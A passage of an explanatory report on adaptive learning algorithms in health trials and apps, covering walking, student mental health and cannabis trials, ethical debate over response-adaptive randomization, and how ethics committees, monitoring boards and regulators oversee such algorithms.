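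Even if the smaller trials had counted harms carefully and found none, that would have been weak evidence of safety. When none of *n* people experiences a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That is about one in ten for the 29 patients who received texts in REINFORCE, and about one in 1,100 for the 3,403 people in PEARL's learned group. PEARL was therefore the only trial that could have ruled out fairly rare harms, and it had a control group to show how many falls or injuries occur without nudges.

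In PEARL, about 10.6% of people assigned nudges withdrew, compared with 13.5% of the control group, so the nudges don't seem to have driven many people away. Lee and colleagues suspect that some people in the control group left because they noticed that no messages were coming, so the gap doesn't prove that people liked the nudges.

### About two minutes of walking a day

Learning added 218 steps a day in PEARL's first month, or about two minutes of walking at an ordinary pace of 100 steps a minute. The estimate for the second month is a minute and a half a day, with an interval that includes zero. Lee and colleagues argue that 200 to 300 extra steps a day can improve health if people keep them up, and that small gains add up across a large population. PEARL could not establish whether people keep them up. Of the four trials, only DIAMANTE compared learned with random messages for longer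 than two months, and its estimate of five and a half extra minutes a day comes from a small sample with groups that were uneven at the start.

The evidence is also limited to particular groups. PEARL's participants were 86% women, averaged 42 years old, and all already owned a tracker. DIAMANTE's advantage was clearest among patients of public clinics, many of whom rarely get this kind of support, but each group had only about 20 of them. In REINFORCE, the benefit seemed concentrated in patients with moderately high blood sugar, while those with the highest levels showed no significant gain. The researchers treat that as a hypothesis for later trials.

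A benefit this small could not justify a serious risk to anyone, but safety constraints on walking apps also sacrifice little of it. If every nudge contributes equally, an availability rule that blocked one in ten of PEARL's nudges would have reduced the average person's daily count by about 30 steps in the first month, or less than 20 seconds of walking.

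## Mental health and cannabis apps: adaptive support for people at higher risk

A badly chosen message could do little harm to most people in the walking and toothbrushing trials. It could do more harm to a severely distressed student or a young adult who uses cannabis several times a week, and these participants may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the app. Limiting the number of messages does not help with that, so someone also has to notice when a participant deteriorates.

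### Twelve small trials with distressed students

Newby, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress*, report an Australian trial called Vibe Up, which was both a response-adaptive trial and a phone intervention. It ran as 12 successive small trials between November 2021 and February 2023. Students recorded their moods for two weeks and then spent two weeks in one of four groups:

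- Physical activity, with daily goals and a seven-minute workout video.
- Mindfulness, with guided meditations of less than five minutes each.
- Sleep, with infographics about habits that improve it.
- Monitoring, with two mood surveys a day. This was the control group.

In the first small trial, students joined the four groups in rotation. After that, a contextual bandit chose a group for each new student based on the results so far and the student's initial level of distress. Its reward was the fall in the student's score on a distress questionnaire that runs from 0 to 126.

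*Protocol for a bandit-based response adaptive trial* (Huckvale, Hoon and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to use an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated benefit and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that, for students with a certain starting score, mindfulness has an estimated benefit of 12 points with an uncertainty of 2, and physical activity has 10 points with an uncertainty of 5. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the totals are 14 and 15, so the next student with that score gets physical activity. Unlike Thompson sampling, this rule always makes the same choice from the same data.

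The algorithm had no minimum or maximum share for any group, and it soon assigned few students to monitoring. The table covers the 1,282 students who completed the questionnaire after the two weeks, out of 1,394 who entered a group.

| Distress at the start | Physical activity | Mindfulness | Sleep | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 161 | 72 | 224 | 37 |
| Moderate | 65 | 201 | 146 | 27 |
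| Severe | 79 | 180 | 61 | 29 |
| All | 305 | 453 | 431 | 93 |

The next table gives each programme's advantage over monitoring in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Distress at the start | Physical activity | Mindfulness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.58 (0.30 to 0.86)* | 0.34 (0.01 to 0.67) | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.73)* |
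| Moderate | 0.45 (0.02 to 0.88) | 0.47 (0.09 to 0.84) | 0.39 (0.01 to 0.76) |
| Severe | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.02)* | 0.53 (0.19 to 0.87)* | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) |

Among severely distressed students, scores fell by an average of 16.6 points with physical activity, 14.5 with mindfulness, 7.6 with the sleep programme and 4.4 with monitoring.

### What the trial could not conclude

The algorithm was meant to find the best programme for each level of distress, but it did not find a clear winner at any level. Physical activity's lead over the sleep programme in the mild group, and over mindfulness in the severe group, could easily be due to chance, although Newby and colleagues call it the most effective option for both groups. The algorithm assigned mindfulness to more than twice as many severely distressed students as it assigned to physical activity.

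Among students with moderate distress, none of the differences was significant, but the estimated benefits were about as large as in the mild group. The monitoring group had only 27 students, so every comparison with it was imprecise. Splitting the 439 moderately distressed students evenly between the groups would have cut the variance of the comparison between mindfulness and monitoring by more than half.

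The evidence is better that the sleep programme suits people with mild distress more than those with severe distress. It did slightly better than mindfulness in the mild group and clearly worse in the severe group. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the groups.

Newby and colleagues calculate that a trial with equal groups would have needed 1,752 students to detect the smallest effect they found significant. But that trial could have detected an effect of this size at every level of distress, including moderate distress, where Vibe Up could not. Vibe Up's sample was therefore smaller partly because the researchers accepted less certain answers.

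Keeping 20% of students in the monitoring group, as I-SPY 2 did with its control group, would have put about 160 more students there. Each would have waited two weeks for a short self-help programme. That wait seems a small harm to accept for a more reliable answer, and far smaller than the harm a larger control group would have caused in the ECMO trials.

It is also unclear how random the assignments were. Rotation isn't random, and the protocol's rule would involve no chance once the algorithm had a student's score. Yet the results paper weights each student by one divided by the probability of their assignment, which works only if each student had some chance of being assigned to every group. The main article does not explain where these probabilities came from. This matters because the odds shifted over 16 months that, according to *Recruiting Young People for Digital Mental Health Research*,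 included COVID-19 lockdowns. If students recovered faster in some months than in others, the weights must be correct to keep that trend from affecting the comparison between groups.

A later analysis by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Predictors of depression outcomes among university students following brief smartphone-based interventions*, shows how adaptive assignment can distort simple comparisons. The algorithm had sent many of the most distressed students to mindfulness, so that group had the highest average depression score at the start. After the two weeks, 33% of the mindfulness group and 36% of the monitoring group had depression scores in the normal range, which makes mindfulness look no better than monitoring. But scores had at least halved for 29% of the mindfulness group, compared with 17% of the monitoring group. The researchers also found that 12% of the 1,282 students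 had no usable depression score at the end, although Newby and colleagues state that all of them completed that assessment.

Vibe Up took several safeguards from drug trials: an initial stage with equal groups, planned interim analyses, investigators who did not know the assignments, and an independent data monitoring board. It borrowed the use of short programmes with fixed content from phone interventions, and it unlocked all the programmes for everyone after the two weeks. A data manager also checked for fraudulent participants after each small trial, which is especially useful in an adaptive trial because false answers would influence which treatment the next students received.

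### MiWaves: learning from 122 people in 30 days

MiWaves is an app for people aged 18 to 25 who regularly use cannabis. In a trial from March to May 2024, 122 participants checked in every morning and evening for 30 days, reporting their cannabis use among other things. After each check-in, an algorithm called reBandit decided whether to send a message suggesting, for example, a way to manage mood or an activity that doesn't involve cannabis. The algorithm kept the probability of sending a message between 0.2 and 0.8, which allows an average of 12 to 48 messages over the 30 days. A separate program chose the message at random from six categories.

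HeartSteps V2 learned about each participant separately, while Oralytics pooled everyone's data. With only 60 decisions per person to learn from, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, chose a compromise. The algorithm models the effect of a message on person *i* as

*θᵢ* = *θ*(population) + *uᵢ*,

where the first term is the average effect and *uᵢ*, known as a random effect, is that person's departure from it. The algorithm updates both every night and re-estimates once a week how much people differ from one another. The more they differ, the more weight it gives to each person's own data.

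In a simplified version with one kind of situation, suppose the average effect is known, the algorithm sends messages half the time, and a person's reward varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 1 point. The weight on the person's own data is then *τ*²/(*τ*² + 4/*n*), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the effect between people and *n* is the number of decisions so far.

| Variation between people, *τ* | Weight on own data after 20 decisions | After 60 decisions |
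|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 71% |

If messages add 0.1 points on average but seem to subtract 0.3 points for one participant over the first 20 decisions, the algorithm's estimate for that person is +0.03 when *τ* is 0.2 and −0.08 when it is 0.4. Sharing data across participants keeps the algorithm from overreacting to a few bad days, but it also takes longer to identify someone who really does respond badly, possibly most of a 30-day trial.

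The simulations were not a good test of that danger. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built simulated participants from data on 42 people in an earlier study of substance use. When they altered the models to create versions with larger effects, they assumed that a message never does harm. The Oralytics simulations had the same gap, but it is harder to accept here because a message about cannabis might conceivably remind someone of the drug. The simulations also could not show whether any algorithm would reduce cannabis use, because they predicted how much people used the app.

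### What the MiWaves monitoring system caught

MiWaves used the same severity levels as Oralytics and a similar fallback method, a 50% chance of a message. Trella and colleagues describe several failures:

- The cloud computer twice ran low on memory, which crashed the algorithm and disrupted the program that delivered messages. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once and led them to add more.
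- On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm did not receive the updated list. It then gave some participants the decisions meant for others. The team fixed this within a day.
- When people travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the algorithm received empty or duplicate data. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, and the algorithm left those data out of its updates.

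The team classified the mix-up between participants as a yellow problem, meaning one that interferes with learning. That is defensible for an app that only decides whether to send a suggestion, but in an app that adjusted medication, giving one person's treatment to another would be among the worst possible failures.

The system also had an alert for anyone who received messages at more than 80%, or fewer than 20%, of decision times in a week. No such case occurred, which is a little surprising. With 14 decisions a week, even a constant 50% chance of sending a message would cross one of those limits in about 1.3% of weeks, or around six times among 122 people over four weeks. The algorithm may have varied its odds enough within each week to avoid this, but a team should also test such an alert with artificial data.

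The alerts for the most serious problems covered the number of messages, their probabilities and the computer's memory. None concerned mood or cannabis use, so a participant whose cannabis use doubled would not have set off any of them.

### Text messages with Mental Health America

In *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, Kumar, Li and colleagues describe a text-message programme they ran with Mental Health America, a large US non-profit. They recruited 1,100 people through the non-profit's website and sent them messages two or three times a week for eight weeks. Thompson sampling decided, among other things, whether a message explained the reason for a psychological strategy and whether it included a link. It took account of the person's mood, energy, distress and recent activity. The main reward was the person's rating of how helpful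 the messages were. For comparison, the system made some choices at random.

The team received only 813 ratings for 8,521 choices (9.5%), from 230 people, about a fifth of those enrolled. Including a link in a message made little difference to how many people replied.

Ratings were somewhat higher when the algorithm chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.76 with the algorithm and 0.68 with random choice in the experiment with links, and 0.73 and 0.71 in the experiment with explanations. Messages with links got better ratings, and the algorithm sent them more often, but this accounts for less than a tenth of the difference in the experiment with links. The rest would have to come from matching messages to people's situations, differences in who happened to reply, or chance. It is hard to tell which, because so few people gave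 several ratings each.

The algorithm recovered from a misleading start. In the first month, messages without links got slightly better ratings, so it sent more of them. As ratings for the links later improved, it sent more messages with links.

The low response rate is also a safety problem. Someone upset by a message may stop replying, and an algorithm that learns only from ratings then receives no sign that anything went wrong.

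### Engagement as a stand-in for health

MiWaves gave its algorithm between 0 and 3 points after each decision:

| What the participant did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Did not use the app | 0 |
| Browsed the app for more than ten seconds but skipped the check-in | 1 |
| Completed the check-in but had not thought about or used any suggestions | 2 |
| Completed the check-in and had thought about or used a suggestion | 3 |

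Cannabis use is one of the inputs to the algorithm's decisions, but it does not affect the reward. The reward is therefore highest for a participant who completes each check-in and thinks about the suggestions, even if they use cannabis every day, and zero for one who quits and deletes the app.

The designers made this choice because they assumed that people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis, and because they needed a signal that arrives twice a day. Ghosh and colleagues add that researchers need engaged participants in order to evaluate the messages after the trial. This last reason concerns data quality, which can improve even if no one's health does.

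Engagement is a reasonable reward when the app delivers something that works and people benefit only if they use it. A person can't try a coping strategy from a message they never open. But engagement is, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, necessary but not sufficient. It is a poor reward when people can engage without doing anything useful, when those who recover stop needing the app, or when people use the app more because they feel worse.

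Vibe Up offers some evidence of the first problem, that completed check-ins may not amount to progress. Its monitoring group had a task much like the MiWaves check-ins, which earn at least two of the three points, and distress fell least in that group at every level of severity. The comparison is imperfect because Vibe Up measured distress, and recording cannabis use may help people cut down even if recording moods does not relieve distress.

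The papers on the MiWaves algorithm and its monitoring do not report whether cannabis use fell. As in Oralytics, every participant received the learning algorithm, so even a clear drop in use would not show that learning or engagement caused it.

Ratings of helpfulness are a better proxy for health benefit than time spent in an app, but people may prefer a pleasant message to a useful one, which is also a problem for chatbots trained on user approval. Vibe Up avoided much of this problem by rewarding its algorithm for lower distress. It could do so because each student received one programme and the algorithm could wait two weeks for the result. An app that makes decisions twice a day may have to use a faster signal, but its developers can still track the health outcome separately and stop the algorithm if engagement rises while health does not improve.

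### Exclusion, detection and referral

Vibe Up had the most detailed plan for participants in crisis. It excluded students who scored 21 or more on a scale of suicidal thoughts, reported psychosis or bipolar disorder, or could not exercise safely. Huckvale and colleagues planned to offer a phone call with a clinician and links to crisis services to anyone who showed a high risk of suicide at screening or told the team about serious distress. Clinical psychologists were on call, and the monitoring board could recommend changing or stopping the trial.

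| Safeguard | Vibe Up | MiWaves | Mental Health America messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of people at acute risk | Yes, by questionnaire | Not covered in the algorithm papers | Not mentioned |
| Detection of worsening | Only if a student contacted the team | No alerts for mood or cannabis use in the algorithm's monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Referral to a person | Call from a clinician | Not covered in the algorithm papers | Not mentioned |
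| Limits on content | Four fixed programmes | Messages from six set categories | Combinations of set components |

Rules on exclusion and referral for MiWaves would normally be in its separate clinical protocol. In their paper, Kumar and colleagues mention that a university ethics board approved their study but do not discuss suicide risk, although the programme recruited people through a mental health charity and the system recorded their distress. In all three cases, the algorithm chose among options that people had designed, so it could not compose a harmful message, but this restriction does not protect someone who becomes suicidal while receiving harmless messages.

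Vibe Up's plan was also weakest after screening. The protocol schedules the suicidal-thoughts scale only once, before the trial. The mood surveys included a question about what people's feelings might lead them to do, with a note that read, "We don't actively monitor responses to this question", and a link to sources of help. It was right to be open about this, but a student who disclosed a plan for self-harm in the survey would have had to seek help on their own.

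Other student trials have more safeguards. *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial*, a protocol, counts a significant increase in suicidal thoughts as an adverse event. Counsellors check for it at every treatment visit, and the team can refer students who get much worse to more intensive care. A self-guided app has no counsellors to do this.

Referral does not guarantee that people get help. In a trial of Cerina, an app for students with anxiety, the team excluded 26 students who reported suicidal thoughts and referred them to the university's wellbeing service. Seven began using the service, ten did not need support, two already had help elsewhere and seven never responded. Few teams publish such figures, and the main Vibe Up article does not report how many students accepted a call or how many had an adverse event.

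It also reports average changes in distress, but not how many students got worse. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the severely distressed students in the two most effective programmes, and about four in ten in the monitoring group, ended with a higher distress score than they started with. Many of these increases would be small or temporary, and the programmes may not have caused them.

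The app already collected distress scores before and after each programme, so an automatic alert could have identified the larger increases without asking students any new questions. On the same assumption, notifying a clinician whenever a score rose by 20 points or more would have led to about 50 calls over the whole trial, or roughly three a month.

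## How ethics committees and monitoring boards oversee adaptive algorithms

Ethics committees have to approve adaptive algorithms whose way of treating people will change after approval. They also face an older dispute over whether it is ethical to shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better. Data monitoring boards have to keep results confidential, even though the odds of being assigned to each treatment can reveal them.

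### The dispute over shifting the odds

Supporters of response-adaptive randomization argue that ignoring the results so far treats patients worse than necessary. Thompson proposed his strategy because he was concerned about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment, and Berry finds it ironic that critics call him unethical for using it in real trials. Kert Viele is a statistician at Berry Consultants, which designs such trials. In *Response Adaptive Randomization*, Viele (2026) finds it odd to think that harming more people in ignorance is more ethical than harming fewer knowingly.

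The ethicists Spencer Phillips Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman made a well-known case against the method in 2015. Viele, Broglio and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of methods for control allocation in multiple arm studies*, list their four main objections:

- A trial of two treatments loses power, which makes research more costly.
- Patients may not understand the design well enough to give valid consent.
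- The trial keeps assigning patients to a treatment after meaningful evidence has emerged that it is inferior.
- Patients who enrol early have a lower chance of getting the better treatment than those who enrol late.

### When one treatment is 80% likely to be better

Suppose 20 of 50 patients have recovered on treatment A and 16 of 50 on treatment B. With a uniform prior, A is about 80% likely to be better. The table shows the average outcome for the next 100 patients if the odds then stay the same.

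| Rule | Patients on A | Chance that a patient gets the better treatment | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50 | 50% | 36.5 |
| Thall and Wathen, *c* = 1/2 | 67 | 60% | 37.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 80 | 68% | 38.8 |
| Everyone gets A | 100 | 80% | 40.4 |

Shifting the odds of assignment toward the treatment that looks better helps participants on average, as supporters say, but here it adds only about two recoveries per 100 patients. There is also a one in five chance that treatment B is better, in which case Thompson sampling gives 80 of the 100 patients the worse treatment.

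The objection about statistical power is strong when a trial compares two treatments. As calculated earlier, a trial that assigns 80% of patients to the better treatment needs 313 patients instead of 200. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, warns that the number of patients on the worse treatment may rise even as their share falls. With a steady 80% split, that number would fall from 100 to 63. The warning applies to trials whose assignment odds change unpredictably, because planners must recruit extra patients in case the split becomes extreme or favours the wrong treatment.

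The objection is weaker when a trial has several treatments. Viele and colleagues simulated a 228-patient trial of three drugs and a control. When the control group's share stayed constant, shifting patients among the drugs gave more statistical power than any of the fixed splits they tested, and typically ten or more additional patients responded. Viele says that Berry Consultants generally avoids shifting patients when there are two treatments. One exception is PROSpect, a trial in children with severe breathing problems, which in effect makes two such comparisons. Its designers chose to shift the odds of assignment because they wanted to treat the children in the trial as well as possible.

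The third objection is about principle. Sim quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who argued that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of B must give the next patient A. This rule would end the trial at 80%, but it would also end almost every other trial, since one recovery on A and one failure on B are enough to pass 80%. Trials that stopped whenever a treatment reached 80% would recommend the worse one up to a fifth of the time.

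Equal randomization has the same problem, because it assigns even more patients to B while the same evidence accumulates. Sim suggests the defence that early results are too weak to act on until a planned interim analysis. If so, they are also too weak to make it wrong to give B to a fifth of patients. Sim's harder question is how much evidence is needed to divert some patients from B, and how much to divert all of them. Trials such as REMAP-CAP use preset thresholds, but choosing them is an ethical judgment as well as a statistical one.

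*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* raises a similar doubt about randomizing more patients after a drug had passed I-SPY 2's 85% threshold. Veliparib's disappointing phase 3 result suggests that it was still reasonable to be uncertain about drugs that had passed it.

### London's reply

The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced equipoise as uncertainty in the mind of the individual investigator. Benjamin Freedman broadened it in 1987 to include honest disagreement among expert clinicians, which he called clinical equipoise. London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, uses Freedman's version to defend shifting the odds. The argument has four steps:

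1. If some well-informed experts recommend B for a patient, a doctor may treat that patient with B.
2. If it is acceptable to give the patient B with certainty, it is also acceptable to give the patient some chance of receiving B.
3. New evidence persuades some experts sooner than others. As long as a reasonable minority still recommends B, the second step applies, whatever the odds.
4. The odds therefore don't have to represent one person's beliefs. They can represent the chance that a patient in an ideal health system would meet a doctor who favours each treatment, as doctors gradually change their minds.

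In the 80% example, a difference of four recoveries would leave many experts unconvinced, so London's test allows the trial to continue. The test might not allow this if B's patients were dying. London admits that someone has to decide when a minority view is no longer reasonable, but offers no rule for doing so. A committee or monitoring board would most need guidance on that decision.

One objection is that the doctors' combined opinion could count as the belief of a single decision maker, which would bring the original problem back. London replies that averaging opinions can produce recommendations that no expert would endorse. Individual experts have no reason to change their practice just because the average has moved, and a profession whose members agree quickly is more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

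Clinical equipoise permits unequal odds of assignment, but it does not show that 80 to 20 is the right split. Thompson sampling calculates the odds from patients' results, not doctors' opinions, and the same results might persuade half of doctors or hardly any. Because clinical equipoise also permits an even split, the choice depends on how each design would affect participants and later patients.

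In *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, Hey (2019) draws a different conclusion from clinical equipoise, arguing that while experts are genuinely uncertain, there is no reason to think that patients gain or lose by being in one group or the other. This goes too far, because experts can disagree about A and B even when the evidence favours A. In the example, a patient assigned to A has an estimated recovery rate eight percentage points higher than one assigned to B.

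The two sides have since found some common ground. Kimmelman and London both co-wrote a paper that came out of a 2025 workshop in Cambridge. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither kind of design should be the default, and that researchers should justify their choice by whether it produces useful evidence, spares participants avoidable harm and makes good use of scarce resources.

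The statistician Colin Begg, who had criticized the Harvard ECMO trial, argued that response-adaptive randomization is "explicitly unethical". In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) reply that Begg's view of equipoise would forbid randomizing patients to a treatment that 40% of experts prefer, even though those experts can give it to all their own patients. That is a good argument against a general ban, but a committee can still reject a trial that would need too many patients.

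### Approving a policy that will change

A committee cannot approve each decision an algorithm will make, but it can approve the procedure that produces the decisions. Baas and colleagues define an adaptive element as a change that researchers specify in advance, that the trial's own data trigger, and that comes with a matching plan for analysis. Unplanned changes usually go to an oversight committee. Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, shows what such a procedure includes:

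| What a committee needs to see | In Oralytics | What can change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Send a prewritten prompt or send nothing | Nothing |
| Update rule | New estimates every Sunday from all participants' data | The estimates |
| Limits | Chance of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8 | The chance, within those limits |
| Monitoring plan | Automatic alerts, daily checks by staff, three fallback methods | Which fallback is running |

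The committee should judge the most extreme treatment that the limits allow. For Oralytics, that meant asking whether an average of 112 prompts in 70 days would be acceptable, even though people received about 48. For Vibe Up, the trial with distressed students, it meant asking whether a very small control group would be acceptable.

In the United States, researchers need the ethics committee's approval before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. The algorithm's new estimates are part of the approved procedure, but a new reward or a wider range of probabilities would change that procedure.

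Committee members may lack the expertise to judge an update rule. Baas and colleagues acknowledge that review committees have more to do when designs are complex, which is especially hard where experienced statisticians are scarce. Researchers can help by simulating the algorithm and showing the committee what it would do after good, bad and misleading early results, as dose-finding teams already do for their safety committees.

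The MRCT Center, a Harvard-based group that works on clinical trial policy, developed the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) with the ethics review company WCG. The framework advises committees to find out where an algorithm came from, what its intended use is and whether anyone has analysed its risks, and to ask for these details if the protocol lacks them. It also warns that full information may not be available for proprietary systems. For an algorithm that learns, a committee can partly make up for missing information by requiring limits that an outsider can check, such as a maximum number of messages a day.

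The level of review depends on risk. Under US rules, a study poses minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. Riskier studies require review by the full committee, while minimal-risk studies may qualify for a faster procedure. Some "benign behavioral interventions" are exempt, but they must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting negative effect. An intervention that sends walking prompts for 270 days would be hard to call brief, even though each prompt is. The risk also depends on who takes part, as the trial with distressed students showed.

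### Monitoring when the odds reveal the results

In a conventional trial, investigators can see that half of the patients get each treatment without learning which one is doing better. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of assigning treatment A equals the current probability that A is better. If that is 80%, an investigator who sees the assignment odds learns the figure exactly. Rules that shift the odds less still hide very little from someone who knows the formula. Thall and Wathen's rule with *c* = 1/2 would assign A two thirds of the time in this example, and an investigator could work back from that to 80%.

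Trials need a firewall that keeps accumulating results from doctors. Typically, a separate statistician runs the algorithm and sends the new odds directly to the randomization system. Doctors receive only the next patient's assignment, while the monitoring board sees the results and side effects in each group. Baas and colleagues warn that frequent analyses without a good firewall put an adaptive trial at greater risk than a fixed one.

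The monitoring board's job also changes. In their rejoinder, Baas and colleagues explain that the board oversees planned adaptations and is not expected to reconsider the algorithm's statistical merits during the trial. Overriding the algorithm without a clear safety reason could increase the risk of a false positive and make the results impossible to interpret. The board would still have to use its own judgment about unforeseen events.

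Suppose the board in the 80% example sees six serious side effects among patients on A and one among patients on B. An algorithm that counts only recoveries will keep moving patients towards A, so the board needs the authority to stop it. Most trials would depend on such intervention because few give the algorithm safety data. But if A merely reaches 80%, as expected under the protocol, the board has no reason to act.

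Many trials have no monitoring board. The rejoinder cites a review of 1,772 randomized trials published in leading journals before 2005, in which only 576 (about a third) had a data monitoring committee or analysed results during the trial. The figure is old and is not specific to adaptive trials.

### Who monitors a low-risk app

In app studies without a board, the people who built or run the algorithm usually monitor it. Gonzalez and colleagues describe how the LowSalt4Life 2 team checks its salt-reminder algorithm. The system produces a report on each participant whenever the algorithm runs. The researchers confirm that updates ran on schedule, download the output and compare it with models fitted on their own computers. They also check the algorithm's calibration, or whether its predicted probabilities match what people go on to do. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that without failure monitoring,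 a team would discover faults only after the trial.

Ghosh and colleagues similarly argue that failures in a learning system can spread quickly and unnoticed. The automatic alerts that Trella and colleagues recommend also go to the algorithm's developers.

The developers are the right people to repair a fault quickly, but they are poorly placed to decide whether their own study should stop. Their checks also mostly test whether the algorithm works as designed, and an algorithm that does can still make people worse off. For a low-risk study, one independent clinician could review withdrawals, complaints and health outcomes every month and have the power to pause the algorithm. That would cost much less than a full board.

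It is hard to tell how often app studies have such arrangements. Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25, most targeting substance use or mental health. They planned to examine ethical considerations, but the studies reported too little about them for a structured summary.

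### Consent to an algorithm that learns

A patient entering a response-adaptive trial has more to understand than one entering an ordinary trial. Sim lists several points: the odds of being assigned each treatment may change, the patient may still get the treatment that is currently behind, and the early trend may turn out to be wrong. In the 80% example, a patient assigned by Thompson sampling has a 32% chance of getting the worse treatment.

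Many patients believe that a trial will choose the treatment that suits them best, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. Berry quotes Meurer and colleagues, who call adaptive trials a partial remedy because they bring what participants receive closer to what they expect. Sim replies that a response-adaptive trial may reinforce the misconception, because it follows the average results of a group and does not fit treatment to the individual. Meurer's survey gives this concern some support, since fewer people understood how the adaptive trial would allocate treatment. Hey recommends that researchers not advertise the changing odds as an advantage to participants. This is good advice even if participants benefit slightly on average, because people are likely to imagine a much larger benefit.

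The HeartSteps V2 phone app adapted to each individual, so participants who expected personal treatment were partly right. But it also sent some prompts that its algorithm predicted would be useless, so that the algorithm could keep learning. A consent form for such an app should explain that some messages are sent as experiments.

Sim also argues that results strong enough to change the odds are strong enough to share with new and existing participants, but recognizes that this would reveal the interim results. Patients on B would learn that four in five newcomers are now getting A, and some might drop out or become discouraged. It seems better to explain the rule at the start and ask participants to accept that the current odds are confidential, as long as an independent board can stop the trial.

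The complaint about early participants is weaker than it first appears. In the example, the first patient has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, which is no worse than in an ordinary trial, and the 101st has a 68% chance. Those odds are still unequal, and the sickest patients often can't wait for better ones.

In an app, who benefits from what the algorithm learns depends on whose data it uses. HeartSteps V2 learned about each person separately, so anyone who received poorly informed prompts in the first week also received any benefit the learning later brought. Oralytics pooled data across participants, so people who joined in 2023 helped to improve prompts for those who joined in 2024. Receiving less well-informed toothbrushing reminders is a tiny sacrifice for early participants, but a consent form should still mention it.

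### Sensor data and people unlike the majority

Learning algorithms can require sensitive personal data. HeartSteps used participants' locations, LowSalt4Life 2 detects visits to restaurants, and MiWaves recorded cannabis use. The MRCT Center cautions that removing names may not be enough, because someone could identify participants by combining datasets. It advises committees to check whether participants consented to future uses of their data and what agreements govern sharing.

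Privacy can conflict with the ability to trace what an algorithm did. The workflow developed from Oralytics and HeartSteps calls for a record of every input and decision, but a complete record of someone's movements is more dangerous than a partial one if it leaks. When a participant withdraws, the team can stop collecting their data and may be able to recalculate the estimates without it, but it cannot undo decisions that the data has already influenced for other people.

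Pooling can also be unfair to people who differ from the majority. Suppose prompts lead nine in ten users to take 100 extra steps but annoy the rest into taking 200 fewer. The average effect is 70 extra steps, so a pooled algorithm will learn to prompt everyone as often as its ceiling allows. It can do better only if its data distinguish the two groups or it also learns about each person, as the MiWaves algorithm did. A committee can ask for outcomes broken down by age, disability or other relevant characteristics. In the Oralytics simulation, pooling did not lower scores for people who brushed poorly, but that result doesn't show whether pooling was fair to groups defined in other ways.

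US rules tell ethics committees not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, as Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval*. Committees may consider harm to a minority within the study, but the finished algorithm's possible later effects on a whole community are largely outside their remit. Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest that researchers themselves identify the groups most at risk and commit to reducing the harm.

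### Experiments outside research review

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers studies that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Separate FDA rules cover clinical studies of products such as drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds the studies. Many experiments with adaptive algorithms fall outside both sets of rules.

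| Experiment | Ethics review under US federal rules |
|---|---|
| Federally funded university trial of a prompting app | Required, unless exempt |
| Company trial of a new drug | Required |
| Study using only data that cannot be linked to individuals | Usually not required |
| Privately funded trial of a wellness app that the FDA does not regulate | Usually not required |
| Company test of which messages keep its own users active | Usually not required |

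A company that tests messages to improve its own app can say that it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. According to the MRCT Center, work to improve local processes is generally not considered research, but may become research if the aim is to apply the lessons more broadly. Even a company that wants to publish is usually outside the Common Rule if it has no federal funding. University policies, journals and some state laws may still require review, and privacy and consumer protection laws apply in any case.

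Ethics committees do not always oversee experiments that companies run for internal purposes. In 2012, Facebook changed how much positive or negative content appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed in their own posts. Although a Cornell University researcher was involved, the university's ethics committee decided that the project was outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The experiment did not use a learning algorithm, but the same reasoning would apply to one that did.

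Google recruited volunteers for its PEARL trial and published the results. If the company had run the same algorithm on the same number of Fitbit users only to choose its next set of messages, federal research rules would not have required it to ask for their consent, consult an ethics committee or look for harm.

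## How regulators review algorithms that keep changing

Companies can run many experiments on their own apps without ethics review, but they cannot sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device without satisfying a regulator. In a drug trial, the regulator reviews the adaptive algorithm as part of the evidence for the drug, and the algorithm stops when the trial ends. With software, the algorithm may be the product and may keep changing after people buy it.

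### Two documents on adaptive drug trials

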